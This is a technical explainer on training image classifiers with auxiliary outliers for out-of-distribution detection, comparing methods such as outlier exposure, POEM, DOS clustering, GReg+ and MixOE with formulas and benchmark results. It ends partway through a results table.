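# Selecting and augmenting auxiliary outliers for diversity in novelty detection

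## How classifiers are trained on auxiliary outliers, and what the outliers miss

By default, an image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes. If a network has learned 200 bird species and receives a photograph of a 201st, it will still output one of the 200, often with high confidence. Research on out-of-distribution detection tries to make the classifier abstain on such pictures, so that a person or a more cautious program can handle them. One effective method is to add auxiliary outliers to the training data. These are examples that belong to none of the classes, and the classifier learns to give low-confidence predictions on them. Although the builders of a bird classifier can download millions of such pictures, they can't know in advance which unfamiliar pictures it will receive.

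Photographs of the 200 species the classifier was trained on are in-distribution (ID) data. Test inputs from other classes are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and they may look almost the same as the ID data or nothing like it. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) built four tests around this difference, using public collections of birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft. In each test, they kept 90 to 200 classes as known and held back another 12 to 55. For the bird classifier, a held-back bird species is fine-grained OOD and a car is coarse-grained OOD.

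### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a detection score $S(x)$ for each input, accepting the input as ID if the score reaches a threshold and flagging it as OOD otherwise. The standard baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The network produces one raw output (a logit) per class, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the MSP is the largest of these. If the bird classifier gives 93% to "song sparrow", the MSP is 0.93.

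Engineers have no sample of the real OOD data, so they set the threshold on ID data alone, usually at the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With 1,000 test photographs of species the classifier was taught, the threshold is set so that 950 pass. If 120 of 400 photographs of species it was not taught also pass, then FPR95, the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at this threshold, is 120/400, or 30%. Zhang and colleagues report the complement, TNR95, which here is 70%.

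AUROC needs no threshold and is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. If two ID photographs score 0.9 and 0.7 and two OOD photographs score 0.8 and 0.3, the ID photograph scores higher in three of the four ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 50%.

### Three ways to train on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the basic method its name and its usual form. Outlier exposure (OE) minimises

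$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, $D_{\text{in}}$ is the ID data and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of auxiliary outliers. The left-hand term is ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability on the correct class. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction on an outlier, and it is smallest when all $K$ classes get an equal share. With four classes, a confident prediction of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% on an outlier costs about 3.46, while an even split costs 1.39. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in their image experiments and 1.0 for text.

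In most of the image experiments they took a classifier that already worked on ID data and fine-tuned it for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Their main ID sets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 everyday classes, and the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large scrape of the web from which they removed the CIFAR pictures. AUROC with the MSP score rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. (Their FPR95 figures do not compare with those below. They treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. AUROC is the same either way round.)

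Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax probability with an energy, $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. The energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had nearly identical softmax confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The energy-based training loss penalises ID inputs whose energy rises above one margin and outliers whose energy falls below another. On CIFAR-100, this loss gave an FPR95 of 47.55%, compared with 58.10% for OE.

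The other common alternative is to give the network an extra output, numbered $K+1$, and train it with ordinary cross-entropy to assign outliers there. The detection score is one minus the probability of that output. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers with such a reject option less competitive than the uniform target, but later evidence on the option is at worst mixed. In a CIFAR-100 comparison in *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), an earlier method with extra outlier classes had a lower FPR95 than OE, 43.36% compared with 49.21%.

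### The coverage problem

All of these losses control what the network does on the outliers in its training set, and those outliers are a finite sample from one distribution. OOD data at test time can come from any other. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put the problem into a bound. Under certain assumptions, and with high probability, a classifier with parameters $\hat{w}$ that minimise the OE objective satisfies

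$$R_D(\hat{w}) \le \min_w\left(R_I(w) + \alpha R_A(w)\right) + \alpha L_c W(D_O, D_A) + O(1/\sqrt{n}) + O(1/\sqrt{m})$$

Here $R_D$, the quantity to keep small, is the expected loss on ID data plus $\alpha$ times the expected loss on the real OOD data. $R_I$ and $R_A$ are the expected losses on ID data and on auxiliary outliers, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of examples of each. $W(D_O, D_A)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real OOD distribution and the auxiliary one, which is roughly the least average distance the outliers would have to be moved to match the OOD data. $L_c$ limits how fast the loss can change as an input moves.

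The bound treats quantity and coverage separately, so adding more images from the same source shrinks the last term but does not change the distance. Ming, Fan and Li (2022) report a result consistent with this in *POEM*. When they trained with three times as many random outliers from the same pool, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 went from 19.25% to 19.19%.

An upper bound only limits how bad the loss can get, though, so a distant outlier set can still work. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of house-number digits with natural photographs as outliers, and its AUROC on a test set of icons rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. Icons are not much like natural photographs or house numbers, and the difference from house numbers probably made the task easy.

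Zhang and colleagues ran detectors trained only on ID data and detectors also trained on outliers on their four datasets, after removing any outliers that showed the test concepts. On coarse-grained OOD, most methods had a TNR95 above about 80%, and training on outliers consistently helped. On fine-grained OOD, every method fell below 30% on three of the four datasets, and the outlier-trained methods did not reliably beat plain MSP. Training the bird classifier on thousands of varied non-bird pictures therefore helped it reject cars but did little to help it recognize new birds as novel.

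The same authors projected the network's internal features onto two dimensions to see why. The auxiliary outliers surrounded the region containing the coarse-grained OOD data. The fine-grained OOD data spread over a much wider area, much of it next to or inside the ID clusters, where there were few auxiliary outliers. A two-dimensional projection of high-dimensional features is weak evidence on its own, but this one is consistent with the detection rates.

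### Hard outliers and varied outliers

Nearly every attempt to close this gap involves two properties of the outliers, informativeness and diversity. Informativeness, or hardness, is how strongly the current model mistakes an outlier for ID data. If the bird classifier already spreads its probability evenly across species for a photograph of a traffic cone, further training on that photograph changes almost nothing. A photograph of a toy parrot that it labels "green jay" with 90% confidence is informative. Diversity is how widely a set of outliers spreads over kinds of content or over regions of the network's feature space, and each method measures it differently. A thousand photographs of toy parrots could all be hard but still cover only a small part of the range of inputs the classifier might encounter.

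Early evidence suggested that diverse outliers improve detection. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from 10, 30 and 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes, and the area under its precision-recall curve (a measure of detection quality, where higher is better) was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively. The number of images may well have grown with the number of classes, so this result does not isolate the effect of diversity. But volume is an unlikely explanation, because they also found that 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked nearly as well as the full set.

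Greedy sampling selects outliers only for informativeness. Chen and colleagues argued that most randomly drawn outliers are too easy to help sharpen the decision boundary, the surface where the detector switches from accepting to flagging. At each epoch, their method draws 400,000 candidates from the outlier pool, sorts them by the model's current probability for the absent category, and trains on 100,000 starting near the low end, where the model is most likely to mistake outliers for ID data. The method is called NTOM with ordinary training and ATOM with adversarial training, which perturbs half of the outliers in the direction that most misleads the model. On CIFAR-100, NTOM had an FPR95 of 36.94%, compared with 49.21% for OE with random outliers.

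With Tiny Images as the outlier pool, ATOM worked better when it skipped some of the hardest candidates than when it always chose the hardest. The pool contains near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures, which look like the hardest outliers, so a parameter $q$ sets the fraction of the hardest candidates to skip. Tuning on separate validation data gave $q = 0.125$ for CIFAR-10 and $q = 0.5$ for CIFAR-100. At $q = 0.5$, the model trains on the candidates ranked from 200,000th to 300,000th in hardness, in the easier half of the list. ATOM's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 32.30% with this setting and 44.38% with $q = 0$. When Chen and colleagues switched to ImageNet-RC, a reduced-resolution version of the ImageNet photo collection with far fewer near-duplicates, $q = 0$ became the best setting and FPR95 dropped to 15.49%.

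The more general worry about greedy sampling is that it can pick too many similar outliers. Ranking candidates by one score ignores how similar they are to each other, so if the model confuses one kind of picture with ID data, that kind can fill the top of the list. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) checked this in *DOS* by sorting a pool of outliers into six clusters of similar content and counting how many greedy picks came from each. One cluster supplied nearly twice as many as another. The skew is moderate, and some of it may come from the pool rather than the greedy rule, since clusters can differ in size.

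Ming and colleagues describe the same weakness in the language of sequential decisions: greedy sampling exploits the model's present estimate and does not explore. Their method, POEM, keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a linear layer on top of the network's features, where NTOM relies on a single estimate. Each epoch it does the following:

- It draws one set of weights at random from the distribution.
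- It ranks 400,000 candidate outliers by how close they lie to the boundary that those weights imply, and trains the classifier on the closest 50,000.
- It updates the distribution with the new features.

This is Thompson sampling, an old technique for balancing exploration against exploitation. Since the weights differ between draws, the picks can differ too, so the method tries outliers that a single estimate would have ranked low.

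| Method | How it picks outliers | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | at random | 9.66% | 19.54% |
| Energy loss | at random | 4.62% | 19.25% |
| NTOM | greedily | 4.38% | 19.96% |
| POEM | by Thompson sampling | 2.54% | 15.14% |

Ming and colleagues made these measurements with ImageNet-RC as the outlier pool. On CIFAR-100, greedy sampling did no better than random sampling, whereas Chen and colleagues saw a large gain with Tiny Images. POEM is best compared with the energy loss with random outliers, because both train with the same loss. NTOM uses an absent category, so the gap between it and POEM reflects differences in both loss and sampling. POEM took 10.3 hours to train, about twice the 5.0 hours for the random version. The six OOD test sets behind these averages contain house numbers, textures and scenes, which are all coarse-grained by Zhang and colleagues'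 standard, so the table is little help in judging how well these methods would detect the unfamiliar bird.

### Choosing outliers or making them

To widen coverage, researchers either choose a better subset of the pool or make outliers that the pool does not contain. Jiang and colleagues choose a subset by clustering the candidates and taking the hardest one from each cluster. Zhang and colleagues make new outliers by mixing existing ones with ID images. In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) use gradient steps to push outliers towards the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues train on the worst distribution within a set distance of the outliers.

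Selecting outliers from a pool keeps every training image real, but it cannot supply kinds of outlier that the pool lacks. Creating new outliers avoids this limit, although the first attempts worked poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues tried images distorted with noise, but the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new OOD data. They also trained a classifier alongside an image generator that produced examples near the decision boundary. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 89.6%, only slightly above the baseline's 88.1%, while fine-tuning the same network on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. The later methods all create outliers by altering real auxiliary ones.

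## Choosing a varied subset by clustering

Diverse Outlier Sampling (DOS), which Jiang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, groups similar pictures into clusters and applies greedy sampling within each cluster. To keep one kind of picture from crowding out the rest, it takes exactly one outlier from each cluster, even if all the pictures in that cluster are easier than those passed over in other clusters.

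### One training iteration

DOS trains a classifier that has an absent category, the extra output numbered $K+1$. At the start of each epoch it draws random candidates from the outlier pool and splits them into batches, one for each batch of ID images. With 64 ID images per batch, the size Jiang and colleagues used, one iteration goes like this:

1. The current network processes the batch of candidates and gives each one a hardness score, $1 - p_{K+1}(x)$. A candidate that the network puts in the absent category with probability 0.10 scores 0.90.
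2. DOS takes each candidate's features from the penultimate layer (the vector of numbers that the last layer turns into logits) and divides the vector by its own length.
3. The K-means algorithm sorts these normalised vectors into 64 clusters, the same number as there are ID images in the batch.
4. DOS keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cluster and drops the others.
5. The network trains on the 64 ID images and the 64 chosen outliers.

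K-means starts from provisional cluster centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. Its aim is to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{x\in C_i}\left\|\frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|}-\mu_i\right\|^2$$

where $B$ is the number of clusters, $C_i$ is the $i$-th cluster, $\mu_i$ is its centre and $h(x)$ is the feature vector of candidate $x$. The training loss in the last step is ordinary cross-entropy on both halves of the batch:

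$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{sel}}}\left[-\log p_{K+1}(x')\right]$$

Here $D_{\text{sel}}$ is the set of outliers that DOS selected.

The clusters are small and last for only one iteration. One of the pools in the experiments, TI-300K, contains 300,000 random pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, which makes about 780 batches per epoch. If the whole pool serves as candidates, each batch gets about 384 of them, or about six per cluster. Nobody has to label these loose groups or decide what they contain. NTOM and POEM choose their outliers once per epoch, while DOS chooses again for every batch, using the current network.

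The batch size determines the number of clusters, so there is no extra setting to tune. However, performance got worse when Jiang and colleagues tried fewer clusters.

### Why the features need normalising

K-means compares points by straight-line distance, which depends on the length of the feature vectors as well as their direction. For example, suppose three outliers have the two-dimensional features (10, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first two are 9 units apart, even though they point in the same direction, which means the network has found the same features in both, only more strongly in one. The second and third share no features but are only 1.41 units apart. With two clusters, K-means therefore groups the second and third together and leaves the first on its own. Normalising each vector to length 1 moves the first outlier to (1, 0), the same point as the second, so K-means groups those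 two instead.

In practice, long feature vectors tend to go with confident predictions, and ID images usually have longer ones than OOD images. Clustering the raw features would therefore partly sort the outliers by the network's confidence, which the hardness score already covers, whereas the clusters are supposed to separate kinds of content. Long vectors also contribute most to the sum that K-means minimises, so they would take up a disproportionate share of the 64 centres. Scaling every vector to length one removes the effect of length, because the squared distance between two vectors is then $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

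Jiang and colleagues tested the alternatives on CIFAR-100 with the TI-300K pool. Raw features and softmax probabilities both gave worse detection than normalised features. Processing the raw features with either of two standard methods, principal component analysis (which keeps only the directions of greatest variation) or whitening (which rescales the directions to equal variation), closed part of the gap. The poor result for softmax probabilities makes sense because they describe an outlier only by the known classes it resembles. K-means could fail to separate a toy parrot from a green handbag if the network classifies both as "green jay".

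### Measuring diversity

The paper defines the diversity of a chosen set $S$ as the average distance from each chosen outlier to its nearest chosen neighbour:

$$\delta(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_i\in S}\ \min_{j\neq i}\, d(x_i,x_j)$$

where $d$ is a distance in feature space. A set counts as diverse if $\delta(S)$ is at least some constant $C$, and a larger $C$ is a stricter standard.

Suppose the bird classifier has six candidate outliers in two clusters, and two can be chosen. Three toy parrots have hardness scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and three kites have scores of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. Greedy sampling takes the parrots at 0.90 and 0.88, whereas DOS takes the parrot at 0.90 and the kite at 0.60. If the two parrots are 0.2 apart and the chosen parrot and kite are 1.2 apart, then $\delta$ is 0.2 for the greedy choice and 1.2 for DOS. The DOS choice has a lower average hardness, 0.75 compared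 with 0.89 for the greedy choice.

The measure is sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose we add the second parrot, which is at a distance of 1.1 from the kite, to the DOS pair. The three nearest-neighbour distances are now 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1, and $\delta$ falls from 1.2 to 0.5 even though we removed nothing from the set.

DOS never computes $\delta$, and taking one outlier per cluster doesn't guarantee a high $\delta$, because the hardest members of two neighbouring clusters can lie close together on either side of their border. A high $\delta$ doesn't guarantee good coverage either, since well-spaced outliers can still leave a whole region of the pool unsampled.

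Jiang and colleagues compared the actual picks using another measure, the Calinski-Harabasz index, which divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them. The DOS picks were much more diverse than the greedy ones on this index, and their hardness scores were about the same. DOS therefore seems to give up less hardness in practice than in the parrot example, probably because most clusters contain at least one fairly hard outlier.

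### Results on CIFAR-100

For their main comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained a DenseNet-101 network on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with each method, using as many outliers as ID images. They ran the comparison once with TI-300K as the outlier pool and once with ImageNet-RC. The figures are averages over six coarse-grained OOD test sets.

| Method | FPR95, TI-300K | ID accuracy, TI-300K | FPR95, ImageNet-RC | ID accuracy, ImageNet-RC |
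|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 47.1% | 74.4% | 10.0% | 73.7% |
| Energy loss | 37.7% | 68.7% | 9.4% | 72.7% |
| POEM | 55.7% | 63.4% | 6.9% | 72.4% |
| DOS | 24.4% | 75.5% | 3.2% | 74.1% |

A network trained without outliers had an FPR95 of 83.0% with the MSP score and an accuracy of 75.6%. DOS therefore improved detection greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. Over three runs with different random seeds, its FPR95 had a standard deviation of 1.36 points with TI-300K and 0.15 points with ImageNet-RC, so its lead is much larger than the variation between runs.

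The four methods differ in their losses as well as in how they pick outliers, so it is hard to credit the whole lead to clustering. However, DOS also beat random and greedy sampling when all three used the absent-category loss. When Jiang and colleagues used the energy loss in DOS with TI-300K, its FPR95 was 29.43%, about 8 points lower than the 37.72% for the same loss with random outliers.

The choice of pool made more difference than the choice of method. Every method in the table did far better with ImageNet-RC, and POEM went from second best to worst when the pool changed to TI-300K. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of TI-300K. I doubt that size explains most of it, since tripling the number of random outliers brought no benefit in the POEM experiments, and the ImageNet results below show little loss when the pool is cut to a quarter of its size. The two pools also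 contain different pictures, and those in ImageNet-RC may be closer to the test sets.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* describes a similar difficulty.

The survey, published in 2025, covers networks that label every pixel of a road scene. Methods in that field use different outlier datasets, and little research has examined how the choice of dataset affects detection.

### Results on ImageNet and with a pretrained model

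The larger benchmark uses ten ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 990 as the outlier pool. The OOD test sets contain plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, DOS wrongly accepted an average of 20.71% of OOD images (FPR95), compared with 23.78% for OE and 36.52% for the energy loss. Its AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was almost the same as that of OE, 96.76% compared with 96.72%.

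Jiang and colleagues repeated this test with only part of the pool. The table gives FPR95 for each share of the pool.

| Method | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 26.12% | 24.20% | 22.18% | 23.78% |
| Energy loss | 32.45% | 30.61% | 29.87% | 36.52% |
| DOS | 21.97% | 21.56% | 21.03% | 20.71% |

DOS lost only 1.26 points when three quarters of the pool was removed. The results for the other methods were less steady. When the pool grew from 75% to 100%, OE got worse by 1.6 points and the energy loss by 6.65 points, and there is no obvious reason why more outliers should hurt. DOS led OE by 1.15 points at 75% of the pool and by 3 points on the full pool, but if much of this change is noise, the 3-point lead is less secure than it looks.

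The same paper also reports results for CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images, after fine-tuning it for ten epochs on the ten-class task. FPR95 was 3.41% with DOS, 4.13% with OE and 10.04% with the energy loss. Without any outliers, the fine-tuned model had an FPR95 of 23.40% with the MSP score and 9.45% with ODIN, a score that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input. Outliers still helped a strong pretrained model, but the choice between DOS and OE mattered much less than on CIFAR-100.

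### The clustering algorithm and its cost

DOS could use any clustering algorithm in its third step, and Jiang and colleagues compared several on the ten-class ImageNet benchmark. Agglomerative clustering starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. K-means++ seeding quickly picks starting centres that are far apart. Spherical K-means compares points by angle and keeps its centres at length one.

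| Clustering algorithm | FPR95 | AUROC | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 20.71% | 96.76% | 4.5 s |
| Spherical K-means | 24.11% | 96.48% | 3.1 s |
| Agglomerative | 38.39% | 95.18% | 0.05 s |
| K-means++ seeding | 48.19% | 95.13% | 2.0 s |

Two versions of a method that fits a mixture of probability distributions on the sphere each took about four minutes per iteration, which was too slow for training.

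Only the K-means version beat OE, which had an FPR95 of 23.78% with randomly chosen outliers. Splitting the candidates into groups is therefore not enough by itself, and the quality of the groups matters a lot. It is odd that K-means and spherical K-means differ by 3.4 points, because they do nearly the same thing on normalised features. The paper gives this comparison as its reason for choosing K-means, but the comparison uses the same four test sets as the main result, which may make the main result look slightly better than it should.

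On CIFAR-100 with TI-300K, clustering took 0.046 of the 0.384 seconds in each iteration, or 12%. Jiang and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for the added time. DOS neared its best detection performance early in training, while random and greedy sampling were still improving at epoch 100.

Clustering time matters much more on ImageNet, where each clustering took 4.5 seconds. Ten ImageNet classes have at most about 13,000 training images, or roughly 200 batches of 64. Clustering once per batch would therefore add 15 minutes per epoch, or about 25 hours over 100 epochs. A team with a large pool would probably want to cluster fewer candidates at a time or stop training earlier.

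### Keeping the easiest outlier as well

Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also cluster normalised features with K-means, but their method, GReg+, keeps two outliers from each cluster. It uses energy to measure hardness, and selects the lowest-energy outlier, which the network most readily mistakes for ID data, and the highest-energy outlier, which is the easiest to reject.

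The two outliers serve different parts of the training loss. Outliers that have already passed the energy loss's margin add nothing to it, so only hard ones are useful there. GReg+ also penalises the length of the gradient $\nabla_x E(x)$ at inputs that are already on the correct side of their margins. This gradient measures how fast the energy changes as the pixels change, so when it is small, similar images get a similar energy. If an outlier clears the detection threshold by 2 and the energy can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, then the detector also flags every input within a distance of 4. Training flattens the energy only around the images it uses, so there is no such guarantee for new ones.

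Sharifi and colleagues reran DOS from its published code, which gives an independent check on the CIFAR-100 results. With DenseNet-101 and the same pool of 300,000 pictures, they measured an FPR95 of 34.92% for DOS, about 10 points worse than the original figure. But OE (60.52%) and the energy loss (64.37%) also did worse than in the original experiments, and DOS beat both by a wider margin than before.

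GReg+ reached 30.55% in this test, and 31.77% without the gradient penalty. Most of its advantage over DOS therefore came from combining clustering with the energy loss. This conflicts with the original DOS experiments, in which clustering worked better with the absent-category loss (24.36%) than with the energy loss (29.43%). The two groups used different training schedules, and the best loss may depend on such details. The ranking also depended on the network. GReg+ did better on a ResNet-18 (50.78%, against 54.62% for DOS), but DOS did better on a Wide ResNet (45.26%, against 48.12% for GReg+).

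DOS did worse in their ImageNet test, which used ten randomly chosen classes as ID data. Its FPR95 of 49.31% was worse than that of both GReg+ (35.08%) and the energy loss with random outliers (45.23%). Its AUROC of 91.97% was still well above the 88.63% of the energy loss and almost equal to the 92.06% of GReg+. Clustering also doesn't always help on small problems. On CIFAR-10, it raised the gradient-penalty method's FPR95 from 7.93% to 11.27%.

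The most worrying discrepancy is in accuracy on the known classes. Jiang and colleagues found that DOS left CIFAR-100 accuracy almost unchanged at 75.5%. Sharifi and colleagues measured 47.7% for DOS in one of their comparisons, against 72.4% for GReg+. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, accuracy was 94.03% for ordinary training, 89.89% for GReg+ and 87.06% for DOS. The absent category might account for some of the loss, since assigning an ID image to it can count as a classification error. Authors also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, although Sharifi and colleagues say they tried several settings for DOS and reported the best. A classifier that mislabels half the images from its known classes is of little use however well it detects new ones, so anyone who adopts DOS should check its accuracy on their own data.

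### Variety without clusters, and pools that contain known classes

A selector can also get variety by sorting outliers according to the known classes they resemble. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) does this for ID data in which some classes (the head) have many training images and others (the tail) have few. It scores each outlier by summing the network's softmax probabilities for the tail classes. Outliers with high scores resemble tail classes, those with low scores resemble head classes, and those in between resemble neither. The method draws evenly from all three groups so that the many outliers resembling head classes don't displace the few resembling tail classes. Computing this score takes much less computation than clustering, but it doesn't separate very different images that have the same total.

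DOS and GReg+ both assume that the pool contains no ID images. This is hard to ensure when the pool consists of unlabelled pictures from where the classifier will be used. Users of a bird app, for example, will upload plenty of song sparrows. If a song sparrow gets into the pool, it will probably be the hardest candidate in its cluster, and DOS will train the network to reject song sparrows. Taking one outlier per cluster limits the harm, but if the pool contained many ID images, they would fall into several clusters in every batch.

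*C-WOE*, a method for these "wild" pools, uses clustering to reduce the harm from the ID images in them. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses the same problem on a benchmark that deliberately mixes ID images into the auxiliary data. When all the outliers come from a different dataset, a network can learn to tell the datasets apart by style, but a mixed pool forces it to use image content.

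### How this differs from coreset selection

DOS resembles coreset selection, which looks for a small, representative part of a dataset so that training takes less computation. Many coreset methods are geometric and discard one of two images that are close together in feature space, because it is redundant. As Jiang and colleagues point out, DOS relies on the same idea, but it chooses outliers to help a classifier reject OOD inputs rather than ID images to help it generalise.

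Another difference is that coreset methods usually pick their subset before the main training begins. DOS can't do this, because the hardness of an outlier changes as the network learns. In *SubZeroCore*, Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025) criticise many coreset methods for first needing a computationally intensive round of training on the full dataset. Their own method needs no training and balances coverage of the dataset against local density. DOS has no density term, because it takes one outlier from each cluster, whether the cluster holds two pictures or twenty.

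*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) notes that most coreset methods assume clean data, and recommends filtering out outliers before choosing a subset. DOS chooses its subset from outliers, so it needs the ID images filtered out instead. A purely geometric coreset method would also be a poor substitute for DOS on an outlier pool, because it would keep a photograph of a traffic cone that looked like nothing else in the pool, even if the bird classifier had already learned to reject traffic cones.

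## Mixing outliers with images of the known classes

Clustering can only select outliers already in the pool. Zhang and colleagues create new ones with Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), which blends each outlier with an ID image so that training also covers the space between them. They released the method as a preprint in 2021 and published it at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2023.

The idea came from their two-dimensional projection of the network's features, in which the auxiliary outliers missed much of the fine-grained OOD data. To make the projection, they added a two-output layer after the network's penultimate layer, followed by a new classification layer. They trained only these two layers, using only ID images, so OOD images did not influence the layout. When they passed blended images through the same layers, the points ran from the ID clusters to the auxiliary outliers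 and covered much of the region containing the fine-grained OOD data. However, the plot may exaggerate how close the new classes are to the known ones, because a layer trained only to separate known classes can discard information that distinguishes new ones.

### The mixing rule and the soft target

Each blend needs an ID image $x_{\text{in}}$ with its label, an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$, and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Linear mixing takes a weighted average of the two images, pixel by pixel:

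$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, blending images of a song sparrow and a traffic cone gives something like a double exposure in which the sparrow is slightly stronger. Cut mixing instead pastes a rectangle from one image into the other, and $\lambda$ is the share of the area that comes from the ID image. The two operations come from mixup and CutMix, standard augmentation methods that normally combine two labelled training images.

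The blend also needs a label. MixOE uses a soft target, which is a whole probability distribution instead of a single class:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}$$

Here $y_{\text{in}}$ puts all its probability on the correct class of the ID image, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The target for the correct class is then $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/K$. With 150 classes and $\lambda = 0.6$, this is $0.6 + 0.4/150$, or about 0.603, and each of the other 149 classes gets about 0.003. The target confidence falls linearly as the outlier's share grows, from 1 for a pure ID image to 1/150 for a pure outlier.

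The full loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}),\tilde{y})\right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted distribution, $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy, and $\beta$ has the role that $\lambda$ had in the formula for outlier exposure. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the loss on a blend splits into two parts:

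$$\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}),\tilde{y}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}),y_{\text{in}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}),\mathcal{U})$$

Each blend is partly a classification example and partly an OE example. If we fix $\lambda$ at 0, the blend is just the outlier, the target is uniform, and the loss is the same as in OE.

MixOE normally draws a new $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. All values are equally likely when $\alpha = 1$, and a larger $\alpha$ makes values near 0.5 more likely. After tuning, Zhang and colleagues chose $\alpha = 1$ for linear mixing on every dataset, and 1 or 2 for cut mixing. They used $\beta = 5$ throughout, the largest value they tried. With $\alpha = 1$, only a tenth of the blends are at least 90% outlier, and with $\alpha = 2$ the share is under 3%. OE, by contrast, uses every outlier whole, which probably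 affects some of the results below.

### Building tests with closely related classes

It isn't always clear whether a classifier should reject an unfamiliar input. Some earlier benchmarks counted a leopard as OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a class for cats. Zhang and colleagues point out that one could just as well want the classifier to classify leopards as cats. This ambiguity mostly disappears when the known classes are narrow, since a classifier of bird species should not label a new species as one of the known ones.

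They therefore built their four tests from datasets with narrow classes. Bird has 200 known classes and 55 held-back ones, Butterfly 150 and 50, and Car 150 and 46. Aircraft has 90 known classes and 10 held-back ones according to the published class lists, although the paper's summary table gives 12 held-back classes. They randomly split each dataset into known and held-back classes three times, and used the other three datasets as coarse-grained OOD data.

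All the methods started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the ID images for 90 epochs, then fine-tuned it for ten more with each outlier method. The outliers came from WebVision, a set of pictures found by searching Google and Flickr for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Zhang and colleagues removed 491,000 pictures related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, leaving about 1.9 million. Because fine-tuning was so short, MixOE used at most about 70,000 of these, half as many as the other outlier methods.

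Despite this filtering, the network was pretrained on ImageNet images that included birds and cars. The comparison is still fair because every method started from the same weights, but detection might be worse for a network trained from scratch.

The tuning was also fairly strict. They chose the settings on one split per dataset and kept them for the other two. The OOD images for validation came from the filtered WebVision pool, so no method could be tuned to unfamiliar birds. If anything, this procedure favoured settings that work on coarse-grained novelty.

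### Gains on new species, and a cost on cars

The table gives the TNR95, averaged over three splits, of a network trained only on ID data and scored with MSP, followed by the change in percentage points with each method.

| OOD data | ID data | MSP | OE | MixOE, linear | MixOE, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Aircraft | 21.4% | −1.3 | +6.1 | +8.0 |
| Fine-grained | Car | 56.1% | −3.6 | +6.9 | +12.8 |
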